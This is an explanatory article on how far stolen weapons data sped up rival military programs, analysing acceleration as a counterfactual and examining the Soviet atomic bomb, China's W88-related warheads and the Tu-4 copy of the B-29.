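# How much stolen weapons data sped up rival military programs

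## What it means for stolen data to speed up a weapons program

Military-technology espionage is one state's theft of the designs, documents, hardware or software behind another state's weapons. States have used agents in laboratories and factories, traders who buy controlled goods under false pretences and, more recently, hackers who break into defence contractors' computers. Their targets have included nuclear bombs, missiles, radars and combat aircraft. Officials in the country that was robbed often measure the loss by the years of work they say the thief has saved.

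In May 2017, Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate Armed Services Committee about thefts of data on the F-35 and F-22 fighters and the MV-22 Osprey, a transport aircraft with tilting rotors. In *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community*, Coats (2017) said such espionage "reduces cost and accelerates the development of foreign weapon systems", but he did not estimate how many years it saved. Critics answer that stolen files are not enough to build an aircraft, and the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have grown too complex to copy from them. Ward and MacGregor (2022), in *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon*, a study for the US non-profit MITRE, take a middle position. They credit most of China's current military capability to the absorption of foreign technology, but count the difficulty of copying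 advanced systems among the limits of that strategy.

Some of this quarrel is about facts, but a good part of it comes from people using "speeds up" for different things.

### Acceleration is a difference between two dates

Acceleration, as used here, is how much sooner a state fielded a capability than it would have without the theft:

acceleration = (fielding date without the theft) − (fielding date with the theft)

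If an air force received a new fighter in 2010 but would have waited until 2013 without the stolen data, the theft sped up the program by three years. Anyone can look up the 2010 date, but the 2013 date has to be estimated because it describes what would have happened without the theft. Any claim about how many years a theft saved is therefore an estimate, even if the person making it doesn't explain how they reached it.

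How much stolen data speeds up a weapons program depends on what the engineers would have done without it. They might have run their own experiments, bought the part abroad, or found the answer in a journal. A stolen file that repeats a published paper does not speed up the program. *The Role of Foreign Technology Transfers in China's Defense Research* (Cheung 2014) cites one study's estimate that open publications can meet 80 percent or more of scientific and technical information needs.

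Besides saving time, stolen data can save money, improve a weapon, and help counter the other side's weapons. One Soviet case shows all four gains. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (US Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) described how Soviet engineers used documents on the F-18 fighter's fire-control radar, which finds targets and directs weapons at them, as the technical basis for the radars of their own newest fighters. The Soviets estimated that this saved them about five years of development. It also saved them research that would have cost $55 million in the United States in 1980. The radars improved because the engineers adopted American signal-processing methods and component designs. The documents also helped them specify equipment to counter the F-18 and the F-14 in the air.

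Only the five-year figure measures time, and it covers one component, not a whole fighter. In the same white paper, the Office of the Secretary of Defense judged that Western technology let the Soviets field more sophisticated weapons, but that the basic time needed to field them stayed about the same. Soviet designers probably used the time they saved to make weapons better rather than to field them sooner. The definition of acceleration therefore has to hold quality fixed. If a theft gives a state a better radar on an unchanged date, the state gets a radar no sooner, but it may get one of that quality several years sooner. Public claims about years saved seldom specify which of these they measure.

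Defensive use of stolen data is easier to distinguish from speeding up a weapons program. Ward and MacGregor separate replication, where an adversary copies a system, from exploitation, where it finds weaknesses to attack. Stealth aircraft, for example, are shaped and coated so that radar and other sensors detect them only at short range. A state that learns from stolen files which radar frequencies detect a stealth aircraft best can improve its air defences without building one itself. It may need only one fact to do this, whereas copying the aircraft requires nearly all of them. A theft can therefore do serious military harm without accelerating a weapons program at all.

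### From the stolen file to the fielded weapon

Suppose a spy obtains the drawing of a bracket that attaches an aircraft's landing gear to its frame. The rival program must still do seven kinds of work before it has a squadron that can fly.

1. **Sorting and translating.** Someone has to find the drawing among everything else that came in, translate the notes and get it to the right design office.
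2. **Understanding.** The drawing gives the thickness of the metal. It may not give the landing loads that made the designer choose it.
3. **Design.** The thief's aircraft has another weight and another engine, so its engineers must rework the bracket.
4. **Tooling.** A factory needs dies, jigs and machine tools that can hold the tolerances.
5. **Production.** Workers must turn out hundreds of brackets that do not crack, which depends on the alloy and on how they heat and cool it.
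6. **Testing.** Engineers load the bracket until it breaks, then fly it.
7. **Integration.** The bracket has to work together with the wheel bay, the hydraulic lines, the brakes and the software that controls them.

The steps in developing an aircraft overlap, and a failed test sends engineers back to design. Good stolen data can save a lot of work in understanding the technology and designing the aircraft. It saves less in tooling and production unless it includes the factory's process sheets, and it cannot replace tests of the rival's own aircraft.

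Sorting stolen data is a large job. According to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Soviet Union acquired about 100,000 Western documents a year around 1980 and used about 20 percent of them in military research, along with about half of the hardware it acquired. China has built a system for the same purpose, with around 400 analysis centres and 50,000 staff according to a 2006 assessment that Cheung cites, though most of what they read is public. Chinese planners describe the full process as "introduce, digest, absorb, re-innovate". In 2014, Cheung matched these steps to the stages of weapons development and found a major bottleneck near the end, in the precision manufacturing that advanced products need.

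Legal purchases give a rough idea of how long the later steps take. The CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* (1984) covers Western plant and equipment that the Soviet Union bought openly for its civilian economy. Getting from first interest to a working factory generally took two to seven years, even though the buyers had the machine itself and a supplier under contract. Defence projects usually moved faster because officials pushed them past the bureaucracy. The figure therefore does not apply directly to weapons, but it makes it hard to believe that having a design is as good as having the product.

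### Why the slowest part decides

A weapons program develops many parts in parallel, and the weapon is ready only when the last necessary part, the bottleneck, is finished. In a hypothetical program, the airframe takes 5 years to design and the engine takes 9, and work on both begins on the same day. Ignoring production and testing, the aircraft would be ready after 9 years.

| Case | Airframe | Engine | Aircraft ready after | Acceleration |
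|---|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 5 years | 9 years | 9 years | none |
| Theft cuts airframe design by 3 years | 2 years | 9 years | 9 years | 0 years |
| Theft cuts engine work by 3 years | 5 years | 6 years | 6 years | 3 years |
| Theft cuts engine work by 6 years | 5 years | 3 years | 5 years | 4 years |

Stolen data that saves three years of airframe work does not make the aircraft ready any sooner, because the finished airframe still needs an engine. Saving three years on the engine makes the aircraft ready three years sooner. In the last row, saving six years on the engine gains only four, because the airframe is now finished after the engine.

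The value of a theft therefore depends on the rest of the program as much as on the files. If a friendly state offers a finished engine for delivery in year 4, the aircraft will be ready in year 5 without any theft, and the same airframe files that saved no time before will bring that forward to year 4. Even without the foreign engine, the theft could save more time than the zero in the table, because managers can move idle airframe engineers to the engine team or spend the saved money there, and some of that will help.

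Stolen data does not remove every bottleneck, because a weapons program needs more than knowledge. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists what a country needs for a nuclear weapon, including enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, money, a test site and institutions that can manage a huge construction project. A country with complete drawings of a plutonium bomb still has to wait until it has the plutonium to build one.

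### Knowledge that files leave out

Codified, or explicit, knowledge is knowledge that people can write down, draw or store in a file. Tacit knowledge is the know-how that people and organisations gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, whose definitions appear in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, say that explicit knowledge can pass between strangers in documents or computer files, and that tacit knowledge cannot, or not effectively. The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. The usual example is riding a bicycle, which people cannot learn from a manual without practice.

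In the best-known test of this idea, *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins followed laboratories that were trying to build a new gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The laser was small and cheap, with parts costing between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was easy to judge because the laser either worked or did not. Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021) that the journals carried very good information on how to build it, but everyone who relied on written articles alone failed. Those who succeeded had spent time in a laboratory with a working laser.

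One cause of the laser's failure was the length of a wire. The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor joined to the top electrode. A builder with only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire between them too long. The wire's inductance (its resistance to sudden changes in current) then stopped the laser from working. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen the metal frame that raised the capacitor close to the electrode.

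For weapons programs, the wire case supports the claim that authors leave out details they do not know matter, and that this can delay readers who try to repeat the work. The argument here needs only that claim. The case does not show that some tacit rules may be impossible to formulate even in principle, as Collins believes, since one sentence about the wire's length would have solved the problem, and a determined state with money for many failed attempts could have found the length by trial. The delay can still be long. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) reports that Western scientists needed twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how little energy a vibrating sapphire crystal loses, partly because they lacked tacit knowledge.

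Tacit knowledge is transferred mostly through people. *The Role of Technology Transfers in China's Defense Technological and Industrial Development* (Cheung, Lucyshyn and Rigilano, 2019) describes the "know-how" contracts that Japanese and Korean firms used to catch up after the 1950s. The contracts gave them blueprints, staff exchanges and access to manufacturing capabilities. A state that hires foreign engineers therefore gets more than the blueprints a hacker could steal.

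How much a country gains from stolen data also depends on what it already knows. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) coined that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it. They traced this ability largely to the firm's existing knowledge, and found that firms build it through their own research and manufacturing. For example, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second one, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did. Similarly, a country that has made jet engines for decades may spot in a stolen turbine report the one temperature it was missing, while a country with no engine industry may not be able to tell which parts of the report matter. This complicates estimates of acceleration, because the states best able to use stolen data are also the ones most likely to have solved the problem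 soon anyway.

Reverse engineering, or working out how an object was designed and made by examining it, draws on the same capacity. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor this way, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense noted that they copied even the part number. The office expected later chips to defeat or at least slow reverse engineering, because engineers would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and then master manufacturing steps that aren't visible in the finished chip.

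Systems integration is the work of making thousands of parts, and the software that runs them, function together as one weapon. Even a perfect copy of a radar needs electrical power and cooling from an aircraft designed for a different one. Its weight in the nose changes the aircraft's balance, and its software has to send targets to missiles that use a different data format. Integration is most demanding in a fifth-generation fighter, which combines stealth with advanced sensors and computers that fuse the sensors' readings into one picture.

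### How good the evidence is

Nobody can observe when a program would have reached the same point without the stolen data. Any estimate of the time saved therefore depends on the evidence for that date, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others.

The best sources are the thief's own archives, once they are opened. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the database of East Germany's foreign intelligence service for 1970 to 1989, which survived the end of the regime by luck and lists 189,725 items from informants. Glitz and Meyersson assigned the items to industries and tested whether an inflow of secrets narrowed an industry's productivity gap with West Germany. They estimate that the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without the espionage. Relatively few high-quality items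 produced most of the gains, which were largest in industries already close to the West German level, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict.

An earlier version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), shows why a counterfactual is useful. It estimates that East Germany's productivity gap in electronics, which was 416 percent in 1989, would have been 562 percent without espionage, so the spying helped even though the industry remained far behind. The paper also finds that espionage tended to crowd out East Germany's own research, which is the idle-engineer problem again. These findings concern productivity in whole industries and don't provide a date for any weapon.

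Court records are better evidence of what was stolen than of how many years the theft saved a rival program. A prosecutor has to prove what the defendant took, and the defence can challenge that proof, but a conviction for theft seldom requires evidence that a foreign factory used the files.

Damage assessments by the victim's government are limited in a similar way. Investigators can establish what left the network, but they cannot see how the thief's designers use it, and agencies that want money for security have a reason to stress the loss. The American white paper of 1985 is better than most because it draws on Soviet data. It warns that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to enhance their own role, but still judges the totals conservative. For China, Cheung calls the value of espionage difficult to gauge because so little information is public.

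The appearance of a weapon a few years after a theft is even weaker evidence that the theft sped it up, because spies steal what weapons designers ask for. In the Soviet system, design bureaus requested Western documents and hardware, and a state commission turned the requests into lists for the intelligence services. Thefts therefore clustered around weapons that engineers were already developing, and those weapons would have followed the thefts even if the stolen material had been worthless.

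Resemblance is the weakest evidence that stolen data sped up a weapons program, and the most popular, as with the many side-by-side photographs of China's J-20 and American stealth fighters. Radar waves and air behave the same way in every country, so designers with the same goal often arrive at similar shapes. Those who want to scatter radar energy away from its source align the edges of wings and tails, slant the sides of the fuselage and carry weapons inside. Designers of military transports tend to put the wing on top and a ramp at the back so that vehicles can drive in. Anyone can also copy an outline from a photograph without stealing data. Stolen data can also help a program without producing any visible resemblance. The F-18 papers led to changes in the signal processing inside Soviet radars, which no photograph of the aircraft would have revealed.

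## Nuclear weapon designs: the Soviet bomb of 1949 and China's small warheads

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, RDS-1, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The explosion was equivalent to about 22,000 tonnes of TNT (22 kilotons). The bomb was a close copy of the plutonium bomb that the United States had dropped on Nagasaki four years earlier, whose design Soviet agents had stolen. In 1951 the same scientists tested a bomb of their own design, so historians can compare the two dates to estimate how much time the theft saved.

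In 1999 a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing designs for small thermonuclear warheads. American officials and scientists argued about how much time the theft had saved, but nobody produced a figure.

### What the spies passed on

The best Soviet source was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British mission at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. In June 1945 he gave a courier, Harry Gold, a written description of the plutonium bomb, including its main parts and their sizes. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* records a second delivery in September, which covered ideas for better bombs and how fast the Americans were producing uranium-235 and plutonium. A month later Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief whom Stalin had just put in charge of the Soviet project, received a detailed plan of the bomb.

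The most valuable thing in the stolen papers was a method called implosion, in which explosives on all sides squeeze plutonium inward. The Hiroshima bomb instead worked like a gun, firing one piece of uranium into another. That does not work with plutonium from a reactor, because it gives off stray neutrons that start the chain reaction before the pieces have fully met. The designers at Los Alamos learned this in 1944 and had to reorganise the laboratory around implosion. In August 1945 the US government published a history of its project, the Smyth Report, which Soviet physicists could read in Russian translation. It covered most of the American program, including reactors and plutonium, but left out implosion.

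Fuchs was one of several Soviet spies at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, was 19 when he gave Moscow the implosion secret, according to MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular history. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied drawings of the moulds for the explosive charges. In 2019 the historians Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes named a fourth spy, Oscar Seborer. A member of his circle told an informant that Seborer had handed over "the formula", but The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reported that Klehr and Haynes were still waiting for files that would show what his work had been. Several sources were more useful than one because Moscow could compare their reports.

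Russian historians later published some of the stolen papers, so outsiders can judge their quality. One of them, Document No. 13, was detailed enough to help Soviet engineers build an exact copy of the device, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Yuli Khariton, the bomb's chief designer, saw it before publication, nearly half a century after Fuchs wrote it, and still thought it too detailed to print.

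### How Kurchatov and Beria used the papers

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet work, began reading stolen documents early in 1943. He became persuaded from them that a reactor could make plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb, which avoided the slow process of separating uranium isotopes. He sent the intelligence service lists of questions for its agents to answer.

Kurchatov could not tell most of his colleagues where his ideas came from. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes the historian David Holloway, who says that Kurchatov instead proposed promising lines of research and made suggestions at meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did their own work. This secrecy made the stolen data less useful, because physicists who did not know they had been given the answer still had to find it, although they could find it sooner if someone steered them away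 from mistakes.

Beria suspected that the Americans might be feeding his agents false information to make the Soviet Union waste money, which was one reason Soviet leaders felt no urgency before Hiroshima. He therefore had the data checked repeatedly. In November 1945 he sent a physicist, Yakov Terletsky, to Copenhagen with a list of technical questions for Niels Bohr, whose answers went little beyond the Smyth Report. Khariton's laboratory repeated the calculations and ran its own experiments with explosives. These checks used up some of the time the theft had saved, but confirming a number is much quicker than searching for it, and the work gave Soviet designers practical skill they could not get from the papers.

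### Why the first bomb was a copy

By the spring of 1949 Khariton's designers had worked out, on paper, a better bomb than the American one, but they first tested a copy of the American design, which had already worked in New Mexico and at Nagasaki. Khariton later said that, because of the tension between the two countries, they needed a first test that could not fail. The Soviet Union had only enough plutonium for one bomb in August 1949, so a failure would have wasted months of production and quite possibly led to the execution of the people responsible.

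Copying therefore bought certainty, and it bought time only if a Soviet design would not have been ready when the plutonium was.

### Plutonium set the date

The main limit on the Soviet program was its supply of nuclear material. At the end of the war the Soviet Union had very little uranium, and a reactor needs tonnes of it. Kurchatov's first experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946 with about 50 tonnes. The production reactor in the Urals, which needed about 150 tonnes, started in June 1948. Its parts corroded, and in January 1949 the operators had to shut it down and reload it, which took about two months. A chemical plant then had to separate the plutonium from the radioactive fuel. The first bomb's charge was ready by the middle of 1949, and the test followed within weeks.

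The Soviet program needed uranium, which Fuchs's description of the bomb could not supply. Soviet search teams found more than 100 tonnes of uranium compounds in defeated Germany, and Kurchatov told Khariton that this had saved about a year in building the production reactor. doc.surf's *Soviet atomic bomb project*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that East German industry later helped to mine and refine more. Seizing the German uranium was not espionage, but it sped up the slowest part of the program. Estimates that credit spies with the whole Soviet achievement leave it out.

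Stolen information also helped with the reactors. The early papers led Kurchatov to plutonium in 1943, more than two years before the Smyth Report made that route public. The practical gain was limited, though, because large-scale construction began only after August 1945, when anyone could read the report.

### How many years the Soviet Union saved

The second Soviet bomb, RDS-2, exploded on 24 September 1951. It was lighter than RDS-1 and yielded about 38 kilotons, and it was the scientists' own design. The simplest estimate takes its date as the one on which the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without the theft:

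September 1951 − August 1949 = about two years

Published estimates are close to this. In April 1951, before the RDS-2 test, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded that Fuchs, Greenglass and two other spies had together advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. The committee relied on confessions and trial testimony and had no Soviet records. Holloway, who used Soviet documents and interviewed participants, judged in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the intelligence, which implies a saving of roughly one and a half to three years. He gave weight to both the spies' detailed description of the bomb and the strength of Soviet physicists, who had studied chain reactions since 1939. According to MiGFlug, historians put the saving at one to two years.

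Soviet participants argued mostly about credit. After the Soviet collapse, intelligence veterans began to say that the bomb was their work, and *Dividing the glory of the fathers* presented their side using material from one of them, Colonel Vladimir Barkovsky. Khariton and Smirnov rejected that claim in *The Khariton version*. *Soviet scientists speak out*, which introduced their reply, notes that they pointed to the nuclear physics done before 1941. Both the physicists and the spies had an interest in the answer, so it is more telling that the Russian foreign intelligence service conceded most of the physicists' point. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior officer, acknowledged the use of foreign data but insisted that Soviet physicists did the lion's share of the work. This is consistent with a saving of two years, because physicists could do most of the work and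 still finish that much sooner with a stolen design.

The true figure is probably below two years. RDS-2 was a more ambitious bomb than a first attempt needed to be, and its designers were less rushed once RDS-1 had worked. Without the American plans, Beria would have put all of Khariton's people onto a simple Soviet design and pressed them to have it ready by the time the plutonium was. They also knew from Hiroshima, without any spying, that a bomb was possible, which was perhaps the most important secret.

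But RDS-2 also benefited from the theft. Its designers had already made explosive charges, detonators and a plutonium core for the copy, and had tested it. A program without stolen data would have had to learn all this on its first bomb. It might also have assumed for years that a gun design would work with plutonium, because the problem shows up in plutonium from a reactor, and the Soviet Union had no large reactor until 1948. Los Alamos took about a year to go from discovering the problem to testing a bomb, with a bigger staff and far better equipment than Khariton had. On this reasoning, the first Soviet bomb could easily have slipped to 1952 without the theft.

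The two sets of reasons roughly offset each other, so about two years remains the best single estimate. A saving of less than one year would mean that Khariton's team could have invented, built and trusted its own implosion bomb by the summer of 1950, which is possible but would have left little room for mistakes.

People sometimes quote a larger number because the bomb surprised Washington. Weeks before the test, the CIA had called mid-1953 the most probable date, according to MiGFlug. The gap of nearly four years is the CIA's error, not the time saved by spying. Its analysts knew little about Soviet uranium supplies or the priority Stalin had given the project. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books that in 1945 many Western soldiers and politicians thought the Soviets too backward to build one for many years. Their forecast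 would have been too late even if no scientist had spied.

### China and the W88

China did not need American secrets to become a nuclear power. It tested a fission bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) notes that it did this on its own after the Soviet Union withdrew its help in the late 1950s. But its warheads were very large. The silo-based DF-5 missile carried a warhead of four to five megatons in a payload of about 3,200 kilograms. An enemy could find and destroy the silos. Missiles on trucks or submarines are much harder to hit, but the truck-mounted DF-31 that China was developing could lift only about 700 kilograms, so it needed a small warhead.

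The American W88 is a small warhead, carried on the Trident D-5 submarine missile, that fits a high yield into a slim cone. In 1995 a man approached the CIA outside China with a secret Chinese document that contained design information on the W88 and technical information on other American warheads. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him, though Beijing's motive remains unclear. American analysts nonetheless accepted that the document held real design information.

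*Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, by John Spratt, gives the most precise public list of losses. Spratt, a Democratic congressman, sat on the committee that investigated the thefts. He reports the intelligence agencies' best estimate, which is that China obtained design information on the W70, a neutron warhead, in the late 1970s, and on the W88 and its re-entry vehicle between 1984 and 1988. China also got classified figures on four other warheads, such as their yields for a given weight, but not their designs. Nobody knew whether it had any blueprints. The W88 has several thousand parts, and most experts found it hard to believe that China had drawings of them all.

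### What the Americans said about speed

The Cox Committee (1999), chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, judged in its May report that the stolen information "saved the PRC years of effort and resources" and helped China build and test a new generation of warheads. It reasoned that the thefts gave China working designs and kept it from pursuing ones that would fail. It added that China's 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996 were too few for it to have developed such warheads alone, when the United States had needed about 1,030, the Soviet Union 715 and France 210.

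The committee did not convert "years of effort", a measure of work, into a date. In the same chapter, it acknowledged that the extent of any acceleration was hard to assess because the committee did not know everything China had taken or how good Chinese designers were, and because a third country might have helped them.

The comparison of test numbers is weak. China went from its first fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, so its scientists clearly learned a lot from each explosion. Writing for the Arms Control Association, the physicist Richard Garwin pointed out that Britain also conducted 45 tests. But Britain had American help with its designs from 1958, so its record does not prove that 45 tests are enough for a country working alone.

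The U.S. intelligence agencies released their own findings a month before the Cox report came out. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, had given the job to a group that included weapon designers from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories. According to CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), they were told to separate what they knew from what they didn't know, what they could not know and what they were guessing. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment* concluded that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's program to develop future nuclear weapons. It let China concentrate on critical paths and avoid less promising designs. The agencies thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own work than to replicate American warheads.

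The April 1999 U.S. intelligence damage assessment attributed Chinese progress to espionage, contacts with foreign scientists, conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and China's own research. It could not determine how much each had contributed. It also found that China's collection effort had not yet led to any new deployed weapon. Measured by fielding dates, the effort had therefore saved no time by April 1999, and any gain would come later.

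Tenet asked a panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah to review the assessment. In CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999), the panel agreed with the assessment, gave no estimate of time saved, and said that China still had "major gaps" in its weapons program. The panel added that other countries had obtained American secrets for decades and American research had generally kept ahead of them, but cuts in that research now made each loss more serious.

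The sharpest criticism came in December from Stanford University. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, objected that the committee had offered no evidence for its claim about "years of effort". The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who wrote the chapter on warheads, accepted that China had tested a device on principles possibly similar to the W88's, but said it was believed to be larger and was not even remotely a copy. He also argued that the intelligence agencies had not confirmed the committee's claim. They had not confirmed the "years of effort", but they had judged that espionage had probably sped up the program, which Panofsky omits when he compares the two reports.

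Spratt's account helps to explain why the committee went further than the agencies. Its staff learned of the W88 loss only in mid-October 1998, with a year-end deadline. The members heard testimony on the loss at two hearings and relied on a few witnesses who lacked the technical background to judge it. They did not call senior laboratory figures such as Harold Agnew, who had run Los Alamos when it developed the W88. Agnew wrote that computer printouts give a general idea of the warhead but that manufacturing it is a different matter. The Americans later had the same difficulty with Fogbank, a warhead material they had to relearn how to make. Despite his objections, Spratt said plainly that China had tested a "W-88 derivative".

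### What the tests of 1992 to 1996 suggest

The Cox Committee was right that China's last tests were meant to develop small, light warheads. The fullest account of the tests is *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* (2025) by Hui Zhang, a Chinese-born physicist at Harvard, which draws on Chinese-language sources that Western analysts had not seen. *Covert Nuclear Testing and the Enormous Increase in Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capability* (Schneider, 2026) summarises his figures. A warhead that Zhang calls the 535, which China tested in 1992 for the DF-31, weighed 210 kilograms and yielded 425 kilotons. The 5×5, which China developed between 1992 and 1996 for a larger mobile missile, the DF-41, weighed 95 kilograms and yielded 95 kilotons. Zhang rates the 535 as 80 percent as efficient as the W88, and the 5×5 as 90 percent as efficient as the W76, an older Trident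 warhead.

These figures weaken part of the Stanford critique. Panofsky thought the DF-31 was extremely unlikely to carry a new warhead, because China had stopped testing and nobody would field an untested design. If Zhang is right, China had tested that warhead seven years before Panofsky wrote.

The warheads' weights and yields do not establish where the design came from, because resemblance is as weak a guide to origin with warheads as with aircraft. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who wants the United States to resume testing, thinks the two warheads could be Chinese versions of the W88 and the W76. Zhang, looking at the same figures, largely denies that espionage brought China significant benefits.

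NDU Press (2015) describes five Chinese tests between 1982 and 1984 on the neutron bomb and on making warheads smaller, so China was already working on miniaturisation before most of the period when it is supposed to have obtained the W88 data. That data cannot have started the program, though it may have helped the designers choose which of their ideas to pursue. The neutron bomb also suggests that turning stolen data into a weapon is slow. China had the W70 information by the end of the 1970s but tested a neutron bomb only in 1988, and it never deployed one.

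### Why only the Soviet case gives a number

Khariton's team designed and tested an alternative to the stolen bomb, and the date of that test is public. Chinese designers may have had a design of their own for a small warhead in 1988, but nobody outside China has seen it, and China did not build such a warhead for comparison. The Soviet designers later described what they had copied, and the stolen papers became public, but China has released nothing similar.

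It was also easier to trace what the Soviet Union learned from spies than what China did. Implosion was secret in 1945, so the detailed design can only have come from spies. By the 1980s, Chinese physicists could draw on forty years of open literature and on visits to American laboratories. A useful hint might have come from a stolen document, a lecture or a declassified report, and the person who used it might not remember which.

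RDS-1 was ready as soon as it had its plutonium, but a warhead for the DF-31 also needed the missile. The Cox Committee expected the DF-31 to enter service as early as 2002. It entered service around 2006, some fourteen years after the 1992 test, and the DF-41 followed about a decade later. Because the missile took longer than the warhead, China could have finished the 535 several years later without delaying deployment.

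That slack was limited because China held its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty that September. If the stolen data saved less than four years on the 535, China could have tested the warhead in time without it. If it saved more, China would have had to delay signing, test in secret or put a heavier warhead on the missile. The 5×5 had no such margin, because its development ran up to the last test. Secret testing may have been an option, since American officials said in February 2026 that China had carried out a covert nuclear test in June 2020. The time saved could therefore be anything from nothing to many years, depending on how fast Chinese designers would have worked alone and what their government would have done about the treaty.

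## Cold War copies: the Tu-4 bomber, the K-13 missile and the Soviet collection program

While Yuli Khariton's team copied the American atomic bomb, other Soviet engineers copied the Boeing B-29, the bomber that had dropped it on Japan. They worked from whole aircraft that had landed on Soviet soil. From 1958, Soviet designers also copied an American missile that had come down in China. Soviet spies collected thousands of Western documents and pieces of equipment, and officials in Moscow recorded their value.

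### Taking a B-29 apart

In the spring of 1945 the Soviet air force had as many as 15,000 aircraft, but only about 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type. The United States had refused to supply B-29s, but in 1944 three made emergency landings near Vladivostok after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews, quietly let them out through Iran and kept the aircraft. It now had three flyable bombers, the wreck of a fourth and the manuals from on board.

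On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered an exact copy of the B-29 within two years. He gave the job to Andrei Tupolev, a designer he had jailed in the 1930s. Tupolev kept one B-29 flying and another on the ground for reference, and his engineers took the third apart in a Moscow hangar. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, they measured, photographed and numbered about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings from this work. More than 900 factories and institutes then helped make the copy.

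The sheet metal caused trouble at once. Boeing had used aluminium skin 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, which Soviet mills could not produce because they rolled metal in metric thicknesses. Using the next size up everywhere would have made the bomber too heavy, and using the next size down would have weakened it. The engineers therefore had to work out how strong each piece needed to be and choose a thickness for it, between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres. The resulting aircraft was only about one percent heavier than the original, but the engineers had to redo part of Boeing's design work.

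Factories also had to learn to make materials and instruments that were new to them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) lists plastics, synthetic fabrics, lubricants, radar and navigation equipment among the difficulties. The hardest item was the system that let gunners aim and fire remote turrets through analog computers, which the designer Ivan Toropov copied, to Tupolev's amazement. Instead of copying the American engine, the Soviets used one of their own, from a design bureau that had long built American Wright engines under licence. They also replaced the machine guns with 23 mm cannon. Nobody in the Soviet Union could make tyres large enough, so agents bought them in the West as war surplus.

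The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. Three appeared at a Moscow air show that August, and Western observers took them for the interned B-29s until a passenger version flew past behind them. The early aircraft had overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that jammed. Regiments could not use them effectively until 1948 and 1949, and by 1950 nine regiments had 32 each.

The Soviet Union took almost as long to copy the B-29 as the United States took to develop it. The US Army ordered the first B-29 prototypes in August 1940. Boeing flew one 25 months later, and the bomber entered combat in June 1944, a little under four years after the order. The Tu-4 took 23 months to fly and three to four years to become useful. Soviet industry started further behind and had just come through a devastating war, so matching Boeing's pace was an achievement. Still, the two schedules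 suggest that having a complete aircraft to copy did not remove most of the work.

### What the copy replaced

Tupolev had begun his own long-range bomber, Samolet 64 ("Aircraft 64"), in January 1945, but Stalin cancelled it when he ordered the copy. How much time the B-29s saved depends on when Samolet 64 would have entered service, and accounts of its prospects conflict. Leonid Kerber, who worked beside Tupolev and wrote the memoir on which Smithsonian Magazine largely relies, recalled that Tupolev expected it to beat the B-29 in range and payload. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes it as behind schedule and short of essential bombing and navigation equipment. Kerber was loyal to his old chief, and a designer's hopes for a cancelled aircraft are hard to disprove. The missing equipment matters more than Tupolev's expectations, because Samolet 64 needed much the same electronics that made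 the B-29 so hard to copy.

Air & Space Forces Magazine seems to exaggerate when it also says that without the Tu-4 the Soviet Union could not have delivered its nuclear weapons for many years. If Samolet 64 had taken six or seven years from its start to reach the regiments, compared with the four Boeing needed, it would have arrived in 1951 or 1952, two or three years after the Tu-4. The delay to nuclear delivery would have been shorter, because the first Soviet air drop of an atomic bomb did not take place until 18 October 1951. A bomber that became ready that year would have delayed the drop by months.

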